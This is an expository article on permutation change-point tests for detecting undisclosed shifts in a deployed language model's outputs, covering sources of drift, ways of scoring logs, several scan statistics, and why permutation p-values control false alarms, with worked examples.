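# Permutation change-point tests for shifts in a deployed model's outputs

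## Why a deployed model's outputs change, and what is logged

A permutation change-point test is a statistical method for deciding whether a series of measurements changed at some point, and roughly when. The analyst first finds the point where the earlier values differ most from the later ones, then shuffles the values many times and repeats the search on each shuffled copy. The copies show how large a difference to expect when the order is random, and the analyst compares the original difference with them. The method works on anything recorded in order, such as river levels or the answers of a language model in public use.

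A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It is *deployed* once people or other programs use it for real work. Much of that use goes through an application programming interface (API), where the customer's software sends a prompt and a model name to a web address, called the endpoint, and gets an answer. The customer sees the name and the answer, but the provider controls most of what happens in between, and much of it can change while the name stays the same.

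### What can change behind one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by where they happen. Some alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Others alter the system around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before each user's text), the safety classifiers, the tools, or the routing of requests to servers. A third group concerns the surface through which users reach the model. For example, a company's chatbot and its API may give different answers under the same name. A change in any of these places is a "silent update" if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it.

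Providers often release new weights under an existing model name because the name is an alias that they can point to a different model. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. Google Cloud offers Gemini aliases that always point to the latest stable version, and OpenAI moved its "chat-latest" alias in August, October and November 2026 (*Changelog*, 2026). These changes are public, but a customer who logs answers under such a name collects outputs from several models in one file.

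Outputs are steadier under a pinned model name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights behind an existing model ID, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behavior. Some changes of this kind are larger. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It kept both model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

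A provider can also *quantize* a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory and money. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured the effect on two of Cloudflare's decision models, which pick one option from a fixed list. On the same 2,400 decisions, 8-bit copies chose differently from the originals 0.88% to 2.12% of the time, and 4-bit copies did so 3.50% to 5.79% of the time. Restarting the server, or switching the serving software, batch size or one low-level routine, changed at most 0.92% of the decisions.

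The serving engine, the software that runs the weights, can change a model's outputs substantially. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) held weights, prompts, decoding settings and hardware constant and changed only the engine. In the most extreme case, a small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference engine and 61.9% on another, Ollama. A larger model's score moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point on the same problems. Part of the variation came from default settings that can be corrected, and the rest came from small numerical differences that grow as the text gets longer. Changing the engine also shifted one model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 percentage points, so safety test results from one engine may not hold on another.

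Hardware and routing faults tend to affect only some requests. InfoQ (2025), summarizing Anthropic's postmortem, describes three overlapping bugs in the systems serving Claude in August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration corrupted output on one type of chip, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), engineers had identified the root causes by September 12. Partial faults are harder for any statistical test to detect. If 16% of the answers in a log are damaged, the average of any score shifts by only 16% of the average shift among the damaged answers.

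Changing the system prompt requires no engineering. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the social network X received a modified prompt, two of which xAI blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) lists a line in the system prompt among the causes of lower coding quality.

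### Answers that vary when nothing has changed

A model does not produce a token directly. For each token $i$ in its vocabulary it computes a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how likely the draw is to pick a lower-scoring token; as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial APIs give varying answers even at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes the answer repeatable.

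A deployed model's outputs change mainly because the server handles many requests together in a batch, and the batch's size and makeup affect how the arithmetic is rounded. A difference in the last digit of a score can switch one token, and that token can change the rest of a long derivation. Rane (2026) measured this effect in *Exact on Paper* by running 3,380 test questions through one unchanged model at temperature zero. Sending the same questions in a different order changed the wording of 29% of the answers and changed the grade of 1.72%, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. All of these differences disappeared when Rane switched to routines whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch.

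"The model has not changed" therefore has to mean that its answers keep the same *distribution* (the possible answers and how often each one comes up), even though individual answers may differ. Chauvin and colleagues use this definition, counting two endpoints as equivalent only if their answers have the same distribution for every prompt. This standard is so strict that a new graphics card can count as a change. They accept this, reasoning that any systematic difference may matter to somebody.

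### Who relies on stable answers

Developers who use an ordinary software library choose when to adopt a new version and can test it first. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that developers who build on hosted models lose that choice, because a model's behavior can change with no new version to adopt. Monitoring speed, availability and error messages doesn't catch the problem, since all three can look normal while the answers get worse. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), silent drift typically takes anywhere from 24 hours to weeks to detect.

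A 2023 study of ChatGPT by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou was an early and much-cited demonstration that researchers might not be able to reproduce their experiments. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found substantial shifts over several months in the accuracy, formatting and safety behavior of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study compared versions that were openly different, though, so it is not evidence that a model changed without notice while keeping the same name.

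Regulators assess a model once and then assume that the API keeps serving it. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, seven publish quantitative safety results, but none lets outsiders confirm that the API is serving the model that was tested. European rules on general-purpose models require monitoring after release, but they rely on terms such as "substantial" change and rarely set a behavioral threshold. Without records linking the tested model to the served one, outsiders have to look for evidence in the model's outputs.

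### From answers to a series of numbers

A change-point test needs numbers, or at least a way to measure how far apart two answers are. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives a general method for producing them. Each interaction in the log consists of a prompt, the model's answer and whatever feedback the user gave afterwards. From these, and from earlier interactions if necessary, the analyst computes a score $S_t$ for the property of interest at time $t$. The test takes the series $S_1, S_2, S_3, \ldots$ as input.

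The simplest score is a flag that is 1 if the model refused the request and 0 if it answered. The average of these flags over a week is the weekly refusal rate. Length in tokens is nearly as easy to compute and sometimes very informative. On a set of hard science questions, Pape and colleagues found that one engine shortened a reasoning model's answers by more than 9,000 tokens on average.

Quality is harder to score. A common approach is to have a second model, the judge, grade each answer, say from 1 to 10. The grades capture things a word count can't, but the judge is usually a deployed model too. If its provider updates it, the grades can shift even though the monitored model hasn't changed.

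Some APIs also return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities in the formula above at $T = 1$. A token with probability one half has a log probability of about −0.69. Log probabilities carry much more information than the text alone because they register small changes in the model's probabilities long before a different word is drawn. They also vary between requests. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, the values fluctuated around a steady average. Access is a bigger obstacle, since only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra does not support them.

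An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that another model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It retains far more of the answer than a single score can, but a shift in embeddings is harder to interpret because it shows that the answers changed and little about how.

The choice of score determines which changes a test can detect. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's experiments on 31,275 public questions, 436 of one 4-bit copy's individual decisions were worse than the original's and nearly as many were better, so the two differed by a net six correct answers. A series of right-or-wrong grades would have looked flat, even though thousands of customers might have noticed the changes.

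### Production logs and probe series

The answers can come from two sources. One is a *production log*, which holds the model's answers to real users. It requires no extra data collection and contains exactly the answers that matter, but the users' questions change all the time. If refusals rise, the model may have become more cautious, or a news story may have prompted more questions that it always refused. Users also adapt to the answers they get, and one long conversation can fill many consecutive lines of the log.

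A *probe series* holds answers to a fixed set of prompts sent on a schedule, perhaps once an hour. Because the prompts never vary, a lasting shift in the answers points to a change on the provider's side. The series covers only those prompts, and collecting it costs money, although modern probes can be very small. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method cheap enough to run on 131 endpoints. Outsiders have no access to other people's traffic, so probing is their only option. Even so, it may breach some providers' terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

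### The vocabulary of a test

Suppose a commuter suspects that her bus became slower when the company changed the route. Her last four trips on the old route took 21, 22, 23 and 24 minutes, and her first four on the new one took 25, 26, 27 and 28. The *null hypothesis* is that the new route made no difference and all eight times come from one distribution. If so, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary. There are 70 ways to divide the eight trips into a first and a second group of four. The averages differ by at least the four minutes she observed in only two of them, the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped.

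The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is 2/70, or about 0.03. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If she complains whenever the p-value is 0.05 or lower, her *false-alarm rate*, the probability that she complains about a bus that has not slowed down, is at most 5%. Her *power* is the probability that she complains about a bus that has slowed down, and it grows with the number of trips and the size of the delay.

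A test for changes in a model's outputs can raise false alarms if it underestimates how much they vary when nothing has changed. Rane built an automatic check that rejects a new server configuration if it flips too many grades compared with ordinary restarts. The check rejected a configuration identical to the reference because its baseline came from a single pair of restarts that happened to agree unusually well. That pair differed on 25 questions, while another pair differed on 62.

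The commuter ran a *retrospective* test, which looks once at a finished record. Continuous monitoring, as Xie describes it, instead updates a measure of evidence as scores arrive, then stops and raises an alarm the first time that measure exceeds a threshold. Every new look adds another chance of a false alarm. Someone who ran a fresh 5% test every day on independent data would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

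Her calculation also assumed that any of the eight times could just as easily have fallen on any of the eight days. A wet week would violate that assumption. Rain slows traffic for several days in a row, so if it began when the new route did, it could produce the same eight times and the same 0.03 even if the route made no difference. In production logs, office hours, school assignments and long conversations similarly make nearby entries resemble each other. Whoever reads the log also seldom knows the date of the suspected change, so the test has to search for it. If one shuffles the order of such a log many times, do the shuffled copies show what "no change" looks like?

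## Searching an ordered series for its strongest split

Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, sets out the usual model for locating a change in a series. The observations $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ come from one distribution, $P$, up to an unknown time $\tau$ and from another, $Q$, afterwards:

$$X_i \sim \begin{cases} P, & i \le \tau \\ Q, & i > \tau \end{cases}$$

The time $\tau$ is the *change point*. Under the null hypothesis, $P$ and $Q$ are the same, so there is no change point. The model allows at most one change and treats the observations as independent.

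A *split* $t$ is a candidate for $\tau$. It divides the series into the first $t$ observations and the remaining $n-t$. The analyst chooses a score $D(t)$ that measures how much the two parts differ, computes it at every allowed split, and keeps the largest value. This procedure is the *scan*:

$$M = \max_t D(t), \qquad \hat\tau = \arg\max_t D(t)$$

The maximum $M$ measures the evidence for a change, and the split where it occurs, $\hat\tau$, is the estimated date of that change. Every series has a strongest split, even a series of coin tosses, so $M$ means little until the analyst knows how large it tends to get by chance.

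### Eight days of refusals

Suppose a developer sends a model the same borderline request once a day and records 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. After eight days the record reads 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The overall refusal rate is one half, so a steady rate would produce about $t/2$ refusals in the first $t$ days. The simplest score is the gap between that figure and the actual count:

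$$D(t) = \left|\sum_{i=1}^{t} X_i - t\bar X\right|$$

| Split after day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Expected at a steady rate | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Score | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The maximum, 1.5, occurs at two splits. The split after day 3 separates three answers from five days with four refusals, and the split after day 5 separates five days with one refusal from three refusals in a row. The record doesn't favor either date. *Graph-based Change Point Detection for Functional Data* (VanderDoes and Chenouri, 2025) breaks such ties by taking the earliest split, here the one after day 3. This is only a convention, so a developer comparing the date with a provider's changelog should check both dates.

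### Scores for a change in the average

This score is a form of the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. A little algebra turns the running total into a comparison of averages:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} X_i - t\bar X = \frac{t(n-t)}{n}\left(\bar X_{1:t} - \bar X_{t+1:n}\right)$$

The factor $t(n-t)/n$ is largest in the middle of the series and shrinks toward the ends. Without it, the scan would keep picking splits near the ends, because at $t=1$ the average of the earlier part is based on a single answer, and one unusual answer makes the difference very large. According to *A new class of change point test statistics of Rényi type* (2019), the maximum of the unweighted difference has no limiting distribution as the series grows, unless the analyst leaves out the splits near the ends or gives them less weight.

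Statisticians call the score above the unweighted CUSUM. Many scans divide it by $\sqrt{t(n-t)/n}$ so its typical size under the null hypothesis is the same at every split. *Power of Weighted Test Statistics for Structural Change in Time Series* (Dehling, Vuk and Wendler, 2023) covers both versions by dividing the score by $\left(\frac{t}{n}(1-\frac{t}{n})\right)^{\gamma}$. The unweighted version has $\gamma = 0$, and the fully standardized one is the limiting case $\gamma = \frac12$.

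A larger $\gamma$ raises the test's power to detect early and late changes and lowers it for changes in the middle. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.4 multiplies the score at the middle split by 1.74 and the score 5% from either end by 3.38. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate rises by a factor of 1.93, from 1.20 to 2.31, which is more than the score rises in the middle but less than it rises near the ends.

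People often open a log soon after noticing something odd, when the change is near the end of the series. Dehling and colleagues prove that the unweighted scan reliably detects a shift of fixed size only if the shorter part of the series grows faster than $\sqrt n$, which is 100 answers in a log of 10,000. At $\gamma = 0.4$ the corresponding rate is $n^{1/6}$, or about five answers in the same log, times a constant that depends on the size of the shift.

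The other remedy is trimming, which excludes splits near the ends of the series. VanderDoes and Chenouri leave out 5% of the series on each side, and Song leaves out 20% in simulations with 120 observations. In a 90-day log, a 20% margin excludes the last 18 days, so the scan either misses an update made in that period or dates it too early.

### Ranks instead of raw values

A single extremely long answer can dominate a CUSUM. Suppose eight answers are 100, 4,000, 105, 95, 120, 125, 130 and 115 tokens long. Apart from the 4,000, the lengths rise from about 100 to about 120 after the fourth answer, but the CUSUM scan puts the change after the second answer, which is the outlier.

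Pettitt (1979), in *A Non-Parametric Approach to the Change-Point Problem*, introduced a test that avoids this problem by using only the order of the values. *Bootstrap Pettitt test for detecting change point in hydroclimatological data* (2024), a case study of a Brazilian hydroelectric plant, gives its score as

$$U_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=t+1}^{n} \operatorname{sgn}(X_i - X_j)$$

where sgn is 1 if the earlier value is larger, −1 if the later one is, and 0 if they are equal. The 4,000-token answer counts as longer than the others, and it makes no difference by how much. The absolute value of $U_t$ peaks at 8 after the fourth answer, where the other lengths shift.

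Using ranks makes no difference for a series of refusal flags. Because each flag is 0 or 1, $\operatorname{sgn}(X_i - X_j)$ equals $X_i - X_j$, so $U_t$ is $n$ times the unweighted CUSUM. In the eight-day record, $U_t$ reaches 12 after days 3 and 5.

Ailliot, Derrien and Niass (2025), in *Note on a non-parametric method for change-point detection*, compared several scans on simulated series of 57 values. Pettitt's original score was slightly more powerful for changes near the middle, and versions that standardize the score at each split were more powerful elsewhere. Averages did slightly better than ranks on normally distributed data, but ranks did better on exponential data, which have a long tail of large values. Ranks are the safer choice for answer lengths because they do only slightly worse when the data are normal.

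### Distances between whole answers

Suppose a judge model once graded every answer 5 and now grades half 1 and half 9. The average is still 5, and a new grade is as likely to be above an old one as below it. Neither CUSUM nor Pettitt's score is built to detect this kind of change.

*Energy distance* compares the two distributions in full. Let $\rho$ be the distance between two observations. Write $d_{PQ}$ for its average between a random draw from $P$ and one from $Q$, and $d_{PP}$ and $d_{QQ}$ for its average between two independent draws from the same distribution. Then

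$$\mathcal{E} = 2d_{PQ} - d_{PP} - d_{QQ}$$

An old grade and a new one always differ by 4. Two old grades never differ, and two new ones differ by 8 half the time and by 0 otherwise, which averages to 4. The energy distance is $2 \times 4 - 0 - 4 = 4$, which is above zero, so it shows the change.

The same formula works for embeddings, with $\rho$ as the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Matteson and James (2013), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Multiple Change Point Analysis of Multivariate Data*, build a scan on this formula because it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. They also let the analyst raise each distance to a power between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the formula would reduce to twice the squared distance between the averages, and the scan would again miss the change in grades.

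To scan with energy distance, the analyst estimates the distance at each split and multiplies it by $t(n-t)/n$ to get a score. *Single Change-Point Detection via Energy Distance with Application to Genomic Data* (Ratnasingam, 2026) proves that in long series the expected score has a single peak, at the true change point. A misplaced split mixes old and new answers in one part, which reduces the distance between the two parts. In a series of 120 answers that changes after the 60th, the expected score at the true split is about $30\,\mathcal{E}$. At $t = 30$, a third of the later part is old answers, so the distance falls from $\mathcal{E}$ to $(2/3)^2\,\mathcal{E}$ and the score falls to about $10\,\mathcal{E}$.

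Leshin and colleagues apply energy distance to live endpoints. They embed the answers, compute the distance for each prompt, and add the results. Since they compare two batches collected at known times, they don't need to search for a split.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a measure of similarity, or kernel, instead of a distance. A common kernel is $k(x,y) = e^{-|x-y|^2/2h^2}$, which equals 1 for identical observations and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a pace that the bandwidth $h$ controls. Write $k_{PP}$, $k_{QQ}$ and $k_{PQ}$ for the average similarities, in the same way as for the distances. The squared discrepancy is

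$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = k_{PP} + k_{QQ} - 2k_{PQ}$$

This looks like the energy formula with its signs reversed, and Song gives the exact connection. If the kernel is $k(x,y) = \frac12[\rho(x,o) + \rho(y,o) - \rho(x,y)]$ for any fixed point $o$, the terms that contain $o$ cancel and the squared MMD equals half the energy distance. Scans that use a distance and its matching kernel find the same split and, with matching thresholds, reach the same decision. Choosing between the two methods therefore amounts to choosing a distance or a bandwidth.

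A change in only a few of an embedding's coordinates can be hard to detect when there are many others. Song simulated a shift in a single coordinate. As the total number of coordinates grew from 5 to 50 to 200, the power of the energy scan fell from 84% to 36% to 16%. A scan that computes a CUSUM for each coordinate and keeps the largest still had 67% power at 200. But when every coordinate became more variable, the energy scan detected all the changes at 200 coordinates, while the CUSUM scan detected only 38% of them.

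### Edges between similar answers

Some scans keep only the information about which observations are close to each other. Chen and Zhang (2012), in *Graph-Based Change-Point Detection*, treat each observation as a point and join similar points by lines, or edges. One way to choose the edges is the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the points with the smallest total length. At each split, Chen and Zhang count the edges $R(t)$ that connect an earlier point to a later one. If the distribution changed, points should lie closest to others from their own period, and few edges should cross the split. The score is the shortfall in crossing edges:

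$$Z(t) = -\frac{R(t) - \mathbb{E}[R(t)]}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[R(t)]}}$$

The expectation and variance are taken over all possible orderings of the points. With $|G|$ edges in the graph, the expected number of crossings is $|G| \cdot 2t(n-t)/(n(n-1))$. In one illustration, 20 points from one distribution precede 20 from another, and 39 edges connect the 40 points. If the order were random, an average of 20 edges would cross a split in the middle. The score peaks at that split.

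The method works for any data with a measure of similarity, including texts. Chen and Zhang applied it to word counts from *Tirant lo Blanc*, a Catalan romance of disputed authorship, to look for a change of author partway through.

A graph scan can detect a change and still get its date badly wrong. Song simulated 500 series of 120 points, each with 200 coordinates, and changed the distribution after the 60th point. Most later points lay closer to the center and about a fifth lay farther out, but the average and variance of every coordinate stayed the same. A model might produce a similar pattern if its answers became mostly more uniform, with an occasional wild one. Song joined each point to its five nearest neighbors and scanned for a split crossed by fewer edges than expected. The scan detected 499 of the 500 changes, but its median estimate of the date was point 34. On the same series,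 the energy scan detected 487 changes and had a median error of two points.

The distances between points explain the wrong date. Two points from before the change are typically about 20 units apart, but an early point is only about 17 units from one of the later, contracted points. Most of an early point's nearest neighbors are therefore later points. In every one of Song's series, more edges crossed the true split than expected by chance, but the score is high when fewer cross than expected. Early points also have fewer edges than average, because few points have an early point as a nearest neighbor. The first 30 or so have too few edges of any kind, including edges to later points, and this shortage produces the false peak.

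Song then kept the graphs and changed only the score. The generalized edge count uses the edges inside each part and also responds when one part has far more of them than the other. It detected all 500 changes, with a median date of 61. A weighted count, which averages the two parts' edge counts according to the parts' sizes, detected only two. *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Change-Point Detection for Multivariate and non-Euclidean Data* (2017) presents scans with both. The weighted count's poor result is expected, since VanderDoes and Chenouri describe it as a score for changes in the mean, and the mean stayed the same here.

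### Changes that the chosen numbers discard

No score can detect a change that the analyst lost when turning answers into numbers. If a model's accuracy falls while the distribution of its answer lengths stays the same, no test can detect the fall from token counts alone, however long the log.

Song gives a short proof. Let $R$ be the fixed rule that turns an answer $X$ into a number $R(X)$, in this case its length. If $R(X)$ has the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$, every number in the log has that distribution, before and after $\tau$. The numbers are also independent, because the rule handles each answer separately. The sequence therefore has the same joint distribution as if the model had never changed, so a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% still has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm.

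In one of Song's simulations, a scan that reduced 200 coordinates to their sum detected 443 of 500 shifts in which every coordinate rose a little. Song then reversed the shift in half the coordinates, so the individual shifts were just as large but cancelled in the sum. The scan detected 34 of 500, not far from the 25 that false alarms alone would produce.

Accuracy can also hide changes, as it did for Blagojevich and Sunderland's 4-bit copy, whose gains and losses nearly cancelled. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these gains and losses "flips". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 evaluations of compressed models and found 145 with exactly the same accuracy as the original model, of which 128 contained flips. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. A separate series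 for each question would reveal the flips.

Some changes appear only in the relationship between two measurements. A model's long answers might become less accurate and its short ones more accurate, while the distribution of lengths and the overall accuracy stay the same. A scan of the pairs can detect this change, but a scan of either series alone cannot. However, including irrelevant measurements adds noise, and if an analyst tries several scores and reports the best, the false-alarm calculation has to account for the search over scores as well as dates.

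### Several changes in one log

A long log may contain more than one change. The usual way to look for several is *binary segmentation*. The analyst scans the whole series and, if the strongest split passes the test, cuts the series there and scans each part the same way, stopping when no part contains a split that passes. Matteson and James's E-Divisive procedure does this with energy distance, but in each round it tests only the strongest split across all the current segments.

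Cutting a series in two works poorly when a second change soon reverses the first. Suppose a fault raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points on days 101 to 105 of a 200-day log. A split after day 100 compares 100 normal days with 100 days of which only five were faulty, so the averages differ by just one point. Matteson and James reduce this dilution by letting the later part end early, so their scan can compare the first 100 days with days 101 to 105 alone. Chen and Zhang's scan compares any interval with everything outside it. Song also describes wild binary segmentation, which scans many randomly chosen intervals, and seeded binary segmentation, which scans a fixed collection of short and long ones.

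A procedure can date changes accurately and still report the wrong number of them. If the only change comes after observation 50 and the procedure reports changes after observations 49 and 51, both dates are off by one observation, but the developer will look for two updates.

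## Judging the strongest split against shuffled copies

A threshold that suits one split chosen in advance is too low for the highest score in a scan of many splits, because the highest of many scores tends to be large even when the series has no shift.

Song measured the effect on simulated series of 120 independent observations with no change. The simulation covered five scans, each at 5, 50 and 200 coordinates, with thresholds meant for the split after the 60th observation. At that split, the false-alarm rates were 4.2–5.7%. When Song applied the same thresholds to the largest score among all 73 allowed splits, the rates were 30.1–51.2%. They fell to 4.1–6.1% when the thresholds came from the maxima of other series with no change, searched in the same way.

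If the 73 scores were independent, at least one would exceed a 5% threshold in 98% of steady series. The actual rates were lower because neighboring splits share nearly all their observations, so their scores are correlated. This overlap also makes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of splits, stricter than necessary. The right threshold depends on the score, the length of the series and the distribution of the data. Song could simulate steady series from a known distribution, but the distribution of a deployed model's answers is unknown, so a permutation test creates its comparison series by shuffling the log.

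### The procedure

1. Compute the score at every allowed split of the original series and keep the maximum, $M_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Put the $n$ observations in a random order, with every order equally likely.
3. Run the whole search again on this shuffled copy and keep its maximum, $M_b$, at whatever split it occurs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ shuffled maxima.
5. Compute the p-value below and report a change if it is at most 0.05.

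$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge M_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The distribution of the maximum across shuffled copies is the *permutation null*, and the $B$ maxima are a sample from it. Ratnasingam uses the permutation null to set the threshold for the energy scan.

It is easy to get step 3 wrong by scoring each copy only at the split that scored highest in the original log. That tests a single split and brings back the false-alarm problem that Song measured. The analyst must also repeat every other choice that depended on the order of the data. For example, an analyst who scans answer lengths, refusals and judge grades, and reports whichever series has the highest standardized peak, must keep each answer's three measurements together when shuffling and run all three scans on every copy. Work that doesn't depend on the order needs doing only once. A graph that joins similar answers, for instance,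 stays the same when their dates are shuffled.

### Why the false-alarm rate holds

The test assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every reordering of the series has the same joint probability distribution. Independent observations from one distribution meet this assumption, but autocorrelated observations generally do not, even when the series contains no shift.

If the null hypothesis is true, the $n$ values in the log are exchangeable. Given those values but not their order, the observed order is equally likely to be any of the $N = n!$ possible orders. The p-value of an order is the share of all $N$ orders whose maximum is at least as large as its own.

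Let $k$ be the number of orders whose p-value is at most $\alpha$, and consider the one among them with the smallest maximum. All $k$ orders have a maximum at least that large, so its p-value is at least $k/N$. Its p-value is also at most $\alpha$, so $k/N$ cannot exceed $\alpha$:

$$\Pr(p \le \alpha \mid \text{the values}) = \frac{k}{N} \le \alpha$$

This is true whatever values the log contains, so it is also true on average over all possible logs. The proof assumes only that the data are exchangeable, so it works for short series, for embeddings with hundreds of coordinates, and for any score, even one that would never detect a real change.

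The proof requires every order to be compared with the same set of orders. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, explain that this works because the reorderings form a group, meaning that undoing one, or performing two in a row, gives another reordering in the set. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, which draw each new part equally from the two original parts. These shuffles do not form a group, and tests that use them raise too many false alarms, even though the comparison looks especially fair.

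### Random shuffles and the added 1

A series of 120 different values has about $6.7 \times 10^{198}$ orders, so analysts draw a random sample of them. The test remains valid because, under the null hypothesis and with the values fixed, the original order and each of the $B$ shuffles are random draws from the same $N$ orders. The original maximum is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ maxima. If there are no ties, it is one of the $k$ largest with probability exactly $k/(B+1)$.

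The 1 in the numerator counts the original series among those $B+1$. Many programs leave it out and divide the number of extreme shuffles by $B$, which seems natural because that fraction is an unbiased estimate of the p-value from full enumeration. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010), the authors calculate the false-alarm rate that results:

$$\Pr\left(\frac{\#\{b: M_b \ge M_{\text{obs}}\}}{B} \le \alpha\right) = \frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B+1}$$

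With 100 shuffles, a 5% test has a false-alarm rate of 6/101, or 5.9%, which is a small error. A 0.1% test has a rate of 1/101, about ten times the intended rate, because the p-value is zero whenever no shuffled copy has a split as strong as the original's, and in a steady series that happens once in 101 tests.

P-values of zero cause the most errors when someone runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene differed, and no correction for the number of tests could remove them. A company that tracks thousands of prompts would have the same problem.

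Hemerik and Goeman accept the formula with the added 1 but consider Phipson and Smyth's proof of it incomplete, because it treats the shuffled copies as fresh, independent data sets. The copies all contain the same values as the original data, so they are independent only once those values are fixed. The group property completes the proof.

Random shuffles can also repeat each other or reproduce the original order, which makes the formula's p-value slightly too large. This matters only when there are few distinct arrangements, and then a computer can list them all.

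### The eight-day record, counted exactly

The developer's record of refusals was 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and its largest score was 1.5. The eight entries can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but only 70 of the resulting sequences are distinct, because swapping two refusals or two answers leaves the record unchanged. If the entries are exchangeable, all 70 are equally likely. The exact p-value is the share of these sequences whose largest score is at least 1.5.

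We can count them by drawing each arrangement as a path that starts at height 0 and goes up one step for each refusal and down one step for each answer. After $t$ days, the height is twice the difference between the number of refusals so far and $t/2$, so a score of 1.5 means the path reaches height 3 or −3. Every path ends at 0 because each arrangement has four steps up and four down.

The *reflection principle* gives the number of paths that reach height 3. If we reverse every step after such a path first reaches 3, it goes from 3 up to 6 instead of down to 0. Conversely, any path that ends at 6 must pass through 3, and reversing every step after it first does so gives a path that ends at 0. The two kinds of path therefore match one to one. An eight-step path that ends at 6 has seven steps up and one down, and the step down can fall on any of the eight days. So eight paths reach 3, and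 by symmetry eight reach −3. No path reaches both, because going to 3, then to −3, then back to 0 would take twelve steps.

Sixteen of the 70 arrangements have a maximum of at least 1.5, so $p = 16/70 \approx 0.229$. Shuffled records produce a split this strong almost a quarter of the time, so the evidence for a change is weak.

The record looks more unusual if we ignore the search. At the split after day 3, ten arrangements score at least 1.5. Five of them have no refusals in the first three days, and five have three. The p-value is therefore 10/70, or 0.143, the smallest at any single split. The split after day 5 also has ten such arrangements, four of which are among the ten for day 3. The search counts arrangements that reach 1.5 at either split, so its total is $10 + 10 - 4 = 16$.

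### Ties, small p-values and computing time

The scan's maximum can take only four values in this example, so only four p-values are possible.

| Maximum score | Arrangements | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.029 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 0.229 |
| 1 | 38 | 0.771 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 1 |

The result is significant at the 5% level only if all four answers come before all four refusals, or the reverse. The actual false-alarm rate is therefore 2.9%, and the test has somewhat less power than one that used the full 5%. A six-day record with three refusals could never reach significance, since the smallest possible p-value would be 2/20.

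Cui, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *ART*, recover the lost power by breaking ties at random. They draw a number $U$ between 0 and 1 and count each tie, including the original series itself, as $U$ instead of 1:

$$p = \frac{\#\{b : M_b > M_{\text{obs}}\} + U\,(1 + \#\{b : M_b = M_{\text{obs}}\})}{B+1}$$

Counting only a random fraction $U$ of the ties, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, makes the false-alarm rate exactly 5%. Over the full list of 70 arrangements, the eight-day record then has a p-value of $(2 + 14U)/70$, which falls below 0.05 about 11% of the time. Two developers with the same record could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Anyone who has to show the result to a provider will probably prefer the cautious version, which counts every tie in full.

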